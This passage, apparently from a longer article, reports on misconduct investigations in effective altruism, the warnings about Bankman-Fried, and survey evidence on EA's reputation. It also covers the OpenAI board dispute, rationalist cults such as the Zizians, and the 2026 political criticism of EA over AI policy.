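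On 20 February Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *A statement and an apology*, identified himself as the man. He had resigned nine days earlier from the board of Effective Ventures (EV) in Britain, the charity that CEA was then part of. The incident had happened more than five years before. He wrote that he and the woman had been friends who were experimenting with unusual frankness, and that he had suggested her for the job but had no part in the hiring decision. He said his worst failing was not noticing how much power he had over her. An early draft of the statement mentioned "feelings of mutual attraction", but he removed the phrase after he checked it with her and learned that she had not experienced it that way. He also disclosed four other occasions when he had expressed attraction to someone in a way he now regretted.

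The woman had told Wise about Cotton-Barratt in 2021. Wise spoke to him and alerted several of his colleagues so that they could step in if it happened again, and the woman thanked her for her help. Cotton-Barratt had joined the board that oversaw Wise's employer in 2020, but Wise, who was his friend, did not tell the board. She had told Toby Ord, then a trustee, but only because he and Cotton-Barratt worked at the same Oxford research institute. The full board heard about it after Alter's article appeared. When someone on the forum asked whether anything would have happened without the article, Wise answered that she hoped she would eventually have seen the need to tell the board, but that "it's possible I wouldn't have".

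The remaining trustees, including Zabel and Beckstead, commissioned an outside investigation of Cotton-Barratt and the community health team. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills led it, and the boards of EV's British and American arms announced their conclusions in 2024.

Cotton-Barratt had described himself as someone who learned too slowly but never quite made the same mistake twice. The boards judged him more harshly, finding that he had made advances to several women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that he made some of these advances after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop. He said this finding confused him, but he accepted that the overall impression was "broadly accurate" and called his actions wrong and harmful. The boards barred him from EV's events, jobs and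 shared offices for two years after his resignation and required him to take training on sexual misconduct before returning.

The boards also concluded that the community health team had made important mistakes, though not deliberately, and they disciplined nobody. They had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise. But no rule had required her to pass the case to a colleague or told her when to inform the board, and the team had not done enough to follow up with at least one of the women. Wise apologised. Cotton-Barratt had told her he might have made a particular woman uncomfortable, and one of her regrets was not contacting that woman. The boards ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a complaint.

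The investigators interviewed women Wise already knew about, so they were unlikely to discover cases she had not heard about. The boards withheld the full report to protect those women's anonymity, and advised readers to give their summary less weight than they would a fuller account.

By March 2023, CEA had begun to look for better evidence about the community as a whole and had announced plans to investigate and improve the experience of women and gender minorities in EA. In *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, the forum discussion of Huet's feature, one woman asked readers not to draw conclusions about EA until the data were available. Young's 2026 estimate still relied on counts of complaints.

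### A harassment case inside CEA

In early 2026, a former CEA employee's account restarted the argument about misconduct. She wrote that in 2024, a few months after she was raped in an incident unrelated to CEA, a colleague wrote a document that described the rape as sex and speculated about her mental health. He sent it to human resources, the chief executive and three others. At least 11 people eventually had access to it, in an organisation of about 50. She found out when one of them told her privately, and nobody in management acted for about nine months.

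She made a formal complaint in 2025, and outside lawyers found that the conduct was harassment. CEA proposed a no-contact order but let them both keep working in the same office, and suggested measures such as "designated walking paths". She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under the UK's Equality Act 2010, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. By the end of the appeal, the colleague had left. CEA hired an experienced human-resources manager, adopted a new policy on professional and personal interactions, and agreed to a settlement with no confidentiality clause.

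The chief executive apologised publicly. He said managers had received the document as a complaint about another colleague's behaviour, and had focused on handling that complaint confidentially but failed to act on the rest of the document. He agreed that CEA should have opened an investigation without waiting for her. She was not persuaded. She thought the document was hardly confidential if 11 people could open it, and she wanted to know why none of them had been alarmed by it.

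She cited Alter's 2023 article as background. She wrote that CEA had already updated its harassment policy after mishandling an earlier case, but only when a victim went public. She doubted that more policies would help, because the people staff were supposed to report harassment to were among those who had received the document. That is a serious objection to the 2024 reforms, which were mostly procedural. She could not tell whether CEA had changed course because of the second investigation or because she had told the board she intended to write about it.

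### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, two of the four trustees who announced the Cotton-Barratt investigation, were central to Alter's second article, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published on 15 March 2023. She reported that at least three people had warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had also received warnings. Her evidence came from seven people and from emails and documents of the time.

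Some of this was already public through Lewis-Kraus's essay and Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022), which appeared within days of FTX's collapse. Alter added the names of the people who received the warnings and a detailed account of what prompted them.

Bankman-Fried had started Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. EA donors supplied the first money, including a $110 million cryptocurrency loan from Jaan Tallinn. Within months, Mac Aulay and other managers had concluded that Bankman-Fried was dangerous. Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer there, said the firm had no clear record of its trades or of how much money it had. Colleagues believed he had agreed to take 40% of the company but then registered himself as its sole owner. Three former employees said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

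In April 2018, four managers confronted Sam Bankman-Fried in Alameda Research's Berkeley office. They had prepared a document accusing him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers. In it they wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He listened in silence, left, and came back the next day to say no. All four resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees.

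Mac Aulay and others took these concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, according to four people who knew of the conversations. In an email that Alter saw, a senior effective altruist wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such worries as "rumor". Bouscal said that MacAskill "basically threatened Tara" in a phone call in late 2018. Bouscal was waiting with Mac Aulay at an airport during the call and spoke to her right afterwards, so her account is largely Mac Aulay's impression as a close friend remembered it. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer Alter's detailed questions while an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, and CEA did not tell Alter why.

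There were reasons to discount Mac Aulay. She had just lost a fight for control of a company, and a senior member of the community told Alter that some leaders already distrusted her because of internal politics at CEA. The departure of the whole management team and half the staff is harder to explain away. Still, nobody who gave a warning said they had reported or foreseen a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after these people had left. MacAskill could not have learned from the warnings that customers' money would disappear, but they gave him grounds not to vouch for Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter in 2022, asked MacAskill whether he would vouch for him, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" That year the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected with MacAskill.

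The investigation that he and Beckstead were waiting for, by the law firm Mintz, found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the alleged fraud, according to *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. Alter had not accused them of knowing, and had written that nobody alleged criminal behaviour by EA's leaders. She had asked why they kept promoting a man whom several colleagues had called a liar, and the finding does not answer that. The post also acknowledges that EV made mistakes that fell short of complicity in a crime. EV UK later announced that MacAskill was leaving its board, where he was still recused from much of the business.

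The Charity Commission (2024), which regulates charities in England and Wales, closed its own inquiry into EV's British arm in May 2024. It found that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect the charity's funds. EV's supporters welcomed this finding in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, which also quotes the Commission's criticisms. The charity had not consistently followed its own financial procedures as its income grew, and it gave trustees and staff no formal guidance on recognising or handling conflicts of interest. Until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, it did not require new trustees to disclose conflicts of interest.

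## What happened to the reputation of effective altruism and AI safety

The scandals of 2022 and 2023 barely changed EA's reputation with the general public, because few people had heard of it. Members lost a good deal of trust in their leaders, and some journalists who covered AI came to describe the movement as insular or as a cult. Surveys give some idea of how FTX's collapse affected EA's reputation, but none isolates the effect of Huet's feature or Alter's articles.

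### The general public

Far fewer people have heard of effective altruism (EA) than say they have in surveys. In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys effective altruists, gets similar answers at first but then asks people what the term means. In a survey from before FTX's collapse, 19% said they had heard of EA and 2.6% passed the strictest checks. The collapse had not made EA widely known by October 2023, when 16% said they had heard of it, about 3% passed a looser check and about 1% passed a strict one.

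The most detailed figures come from Pulse, a survey of about 5,600 US adults that Rethink Priorities ran between February and April 2025. About 12% claimed to know of EA, but 8% also claimed to know of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Only 1% to 2% could roughly say what EA was. Of those, 65% to 70% viewed it favourably and 20% to 28% unfavourably, depending on how strictly the researchers judged the answers. People who had also heard of FTX gave EA a lower average rating (4.4) than those who understood the term best (5.6).

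The favourability figures come from only about 55 to 110 people, or 1% to 2% of 5,600. In the previous wave, a survey of 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining what EA was. All nine disliked EA, and they made up more than half of those who disliked it. FTX may therefore account for much of the hostility among people who know of EA, though people who followed the scandal may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

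Twenty percent of Americans had heard of Bankman-Fried, far more than could explain EA, so most of those who knew of him could not have held his fraud against the movement. About as many people said they had heard of MacAskill as said they had heard of a name the researchers had invented.

Rethink Priorities also read a short description of EA to people who had not heard of it. The description mentioned charities, global poverty, factory farming and AI, but not the scandals. In 2025, 57% responded favourably, 36% were neutral and 7% responded unfavourably. Support had fallen since 2024, from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. The scandals probably did not cause the decline, because these people had not heard of EA. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published later results, so there are no comparable figures for the political attacks on EA in September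 2026.

### Students

In June 2023, CEA collected the early evidence in a forum post, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, which its interim managing director, Ben West, introduced. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers on American campuses found 233 students who had come across EA. When asked what it meant and where they had first heard of it, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, CEA asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

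A reader of the post pointed out that someone who discovered EA in 2020 and stopped liking it in November 2022 could truthfully answer both questions in the student interviews without mentioning FTX. The reader suggested asking students directly whether they had any concerns about EA. The interviews ended in the month Alter's first article came out and before Huet's appeared, so they provide almost no evidence of how students reacted to the reports of misconduct.

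### Members

FTX's collapse damaged effective altruism's reputation much more among effective altruists themselves. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found that by December 2022 about half of the respondents had concerns about the community, its central organisations or their leaders because of the crisis. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leadership. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction with the community both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score the second time and 4% a higher one. Two-thirds of the drops were of a single point on the ten-point scale.

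A year later, average satisfaction had slipped again, from 6.99 to 6.77. In those twelve months, Time and Bloomberg published their investigations, Cotton-Barratt resigned, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and OpenAI's board fired its chief executive. The averages can't show how much each event contributed to the fall, but the researchers also asked members for reasons they might be dissatisfied. Of the 398 people who took the survey, 304 answered in their own words.

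| Reason for dissatisfaction | Share who called it very important |
|---|---|
| How EA ranks causes | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
| Diversity, inclusion and justice | 19% |
| Scandals of any kind | 18% |
| FTX in particular | 13% |
| The OpenAI dispute in particular | 4% |
| Harassment scandals in particular | 3% |
| Too much focus on AI, extinction risk or longtermism | 16% |

Misconduct was among the reasons, but only about nine people (3% of 304) cited it. Concern was probably more widespread, because the researchers counted complaints about sexism under diversity, which 38% of respondents mentioned as at least a slightly important reason. Press coverage was not one of the categories, but the articles may still have had an influence, because a member who learned about harassment from Time would presumably have complained about the harassment itself.

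Members did change how they presented themselves. In the same survey, 31% said they had stopped using the name "EA" while continuing to promote its ideas or projects, 15% said they had stopped promoting EA for a time, and only 2.5% said they had stopped donating. Many seem to have kept their beliefs but decided the name had become a liability.

Satisfaction looked steadier in the larger EA Survey of 2024, where it averaged 7.11, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. The differences were not statistically significant. Men averaged 7.24 and everyone else 6.88, almost the same gap as in the previous survey. That gap should have widened if the reports of misconduct had made women who stayed in EA much less happy than the men.

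People who left are largely missing from these figures. A woman who quit after being harassed, or after reading about other women's harassment, would be unlikely to fill in a survey of members. The researchers acknowledged this, but noted that unhappy members might be especially keen to answer. In 2023, the forum post advertising the survey also advertised a separate one about harassment, which may have drawn in people concerned about harassment.

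Activity data include some of the people who drifted away. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) examined donations, pledges, newsletter subscriptions and web traffic, and found a "broad-based and worrisome deterioration". CEA's programmes shrank moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025 (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026, *CEA is growing again*). Neither trend measures reputation alone, because EA lost one of its largest funders in 2022 and the recovery followed a growth campaign that included a new career bootcamp and a large online event.

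Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of Huet's feature, which would have required questioning the same people just before and just after it appeared, or showing it to a random half of a sample. CEA's 2023 post listed "other recent community situations" among the things its surveys had not tested. A commenter on the post guessed that FTX had received so much more coverage than anything else that other scandals would hardly register.

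The same post did not establish what influential outsiders thought. One reader suspected that opinion had soured most among people who knew of EA but weren't part of it, such as Bay Area technology workers and machine-learning researchers, and asked whether anyone planned to survey them. CEA knew of no such plans. It had heard that FTX had "unusually spooked" people in policy and found this plausible, but West guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much others cared about EA's troubles. Without a survey, the best evidence is what journalists and political writers published.

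### The OpenAI board dispute

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, without much explanation. Almost all of its staff revolted, and within five days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Many writers attributed the firing to the movement.

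Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, a Fortune newsletter, compared Altman with Bankman-Fried and described the "cult-like behavior" of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had led staff in a chant and burned a wooden effigy of a misaligned AI. Roberts admitted that he did not know whether Sutskever was an effective altruist, which makes the story poor evidence about the movement. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* reported that critics called EA a "dangerous cult", but also included an OpenAI spokesman's statement that none of its board members were effective altruists. The British columnist Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, went further and wrote that the board consisted of EA enthusiasts. The Wall Street Journal was more measured, calling the movement "insular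 and multifaceted" in a sentence that Ped30 quoted in *WSJ* (2023).

This picture resembles Huet's, but there is little sign that these writers took it from her. Roberts mentioned FTX but not sexual misconduct, and Platformer dated the collapse of EA's reputation to the previous year, before either investigation came out. The dispute itself also damaged AI safety. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made no distinction between the philanthropic movement and the research field when he complained that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a term of abuse for people who want to slow technology down.)

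Huet covered the dispute in a five-part season of Bloomberg's podcast Foundering, which began in June 2024 with *OpenAI Part 1* (2024). The season focused on Sam Altman, who was building advanced AI, whereas her 2023 feature had focused on people who feared it. In Marketplace's *The making of Sam Altman* (2024), she said that the failed attempt to remove Altman had left him more powerful, and that the series had concluded he was "slippery". Two episodes contrasted his support for a universal basic income with the poverty of his estranged sister, who said the family's offers of help came with heavy conditions. Their mother replied that the family loved her and had tried to help.

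Huet said that when interviewers asked Altman about his firing, he would ask why they wanted to discuss "this drama" when they could be discussing artificial general intelligence. Women in her 2023 feature had described peers who brushed aside misconduct for a similar reason. Altman was not an ally of EA, which he had called an "incredibly flawed movement", so people who feared an AI catastrophe were not the only ones who deflected questions this way.

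### The Zizians and an inside account

In 2025, journalists again used the word "cult" in coverage of the rationalists after a series of killings. The suspects belonged to the Zizians, a small group of vegan anarchists who had broken with the main rationalist organisations years earlier. Newspapers compared them to the Manson Family. The killings revived Huet's question of whether rationalist ideas could themselves do harm, although a breakaway group's crimes are weak evidence about the community it left.

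Huet's feature had by then become a reference on the community. Wikipedia's article on the rationalists cites it repeatedly and quotes her view that their way of thinking can "provide cover for destructive or despicable behavior". Wikipedia's article on effective altruism uses it as a report about effective altruists, although much of it was about rationalists.

The most searching reply came from Brennan, a rationalist, whose essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* appeared in Asterisk magazine in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people, including former partners, who had been associated with various groups in or near the rationalist community. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The Zizians were the most violent, and Brennan linked them to six deaths.

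Academics who study abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as excuses, and look for the real cause in isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed. The Zizians had argued for years that a person under threat should always escalate, and Brennan thought they attacked people because they believed this. Brennan admitted that this explanation was speculative, since the group had no former members to interview.

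Brennan also added to Huet's reporting on Brent Dill, who led a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus. Dill persuaded some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so helping him was worth any sacrifice. Huet had attributed the same reasoning to fear of AI, but here the justification was one man's supposed genius rather than the survival of humanity. If a follower objected to Dill's conduct, he consulted several others and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

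Many people held the same beliefs without coming to harm. Brennan described an early group house whose residents thought they were helping to save the world and spent their time learning to drive, finding programming jobs and playing games. At Leverage Research, an organisation on the edge of the community, teams with a practical goal such as launching a cryptocurrency stayed healthier than teams that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another's minds. Brennan concluded that beliefs became dangerous when a group was cut off from other people and had no outside test of whether it was succeeding. One interviewee doubted that rationalist groups were unusually harmful and thought they were only "more interestingly dysfunctional".

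### The politics of AI in 2026

By September 2026 American politicians and commentators were attacking EA for its influence on AI policy. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, reported that Donald Trump had criticized EA by name. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, called EA the "unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to direct everyone else.

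Critics with quite different politics used similar language. Johnson, whose newsletter warns of a descent into fascism, described the movement as awaiting a "Machine God". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called EA "a dangerous cult" and warned that Anthropic's IPO would bring it billions of dollars. Torres had made the same charge in a December 2025 article. Torres still put FTX first, writing that the "most obvious thing to mention" against EA was that it had produced Bankman-Fried.

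*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) was the essay closest to the 2023 investigations, and was prompted by an Anthropic researcher's public resignation that September. Duncan traced a history of "salvation stories" and "abusive experiments" among the rationalists, and argued that it mattered because people from that community were now asking for public trust on AI. That history is a fair reason to doubt the community's judgement about its own leaders, but a much weaker reason to reject a technical argument about AI, because people outside the community can check the argument.

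Other critics objected to EA's power and said little about its members' private lives. Rao (2026) had known many rationalists for almost twenty years and had considered them harmless, but wrote in *EA Safety* that they were now too consequential to ignore. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Sankar had made the opposite complaint, that it was trying to keep AI from the public. Neither complaint depends on what Huet or Alter reported.

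### Concern about AI

While these attacks were appearing, many Americans were worried about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

That figure measures concern about the danger, but gives almost no information about attitudes to the movement that warned of it. If about 3% of adults know what EA is, which is at the high end of the estimates, then at least 70 of those 73 percentage points come from people who don't. They may have got their fears from the news, films or using the technology. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* accordingly treats concern about AI and attitudes to EA as separate topics. Someone can also share the fear but distrust the movement, as Williams does.
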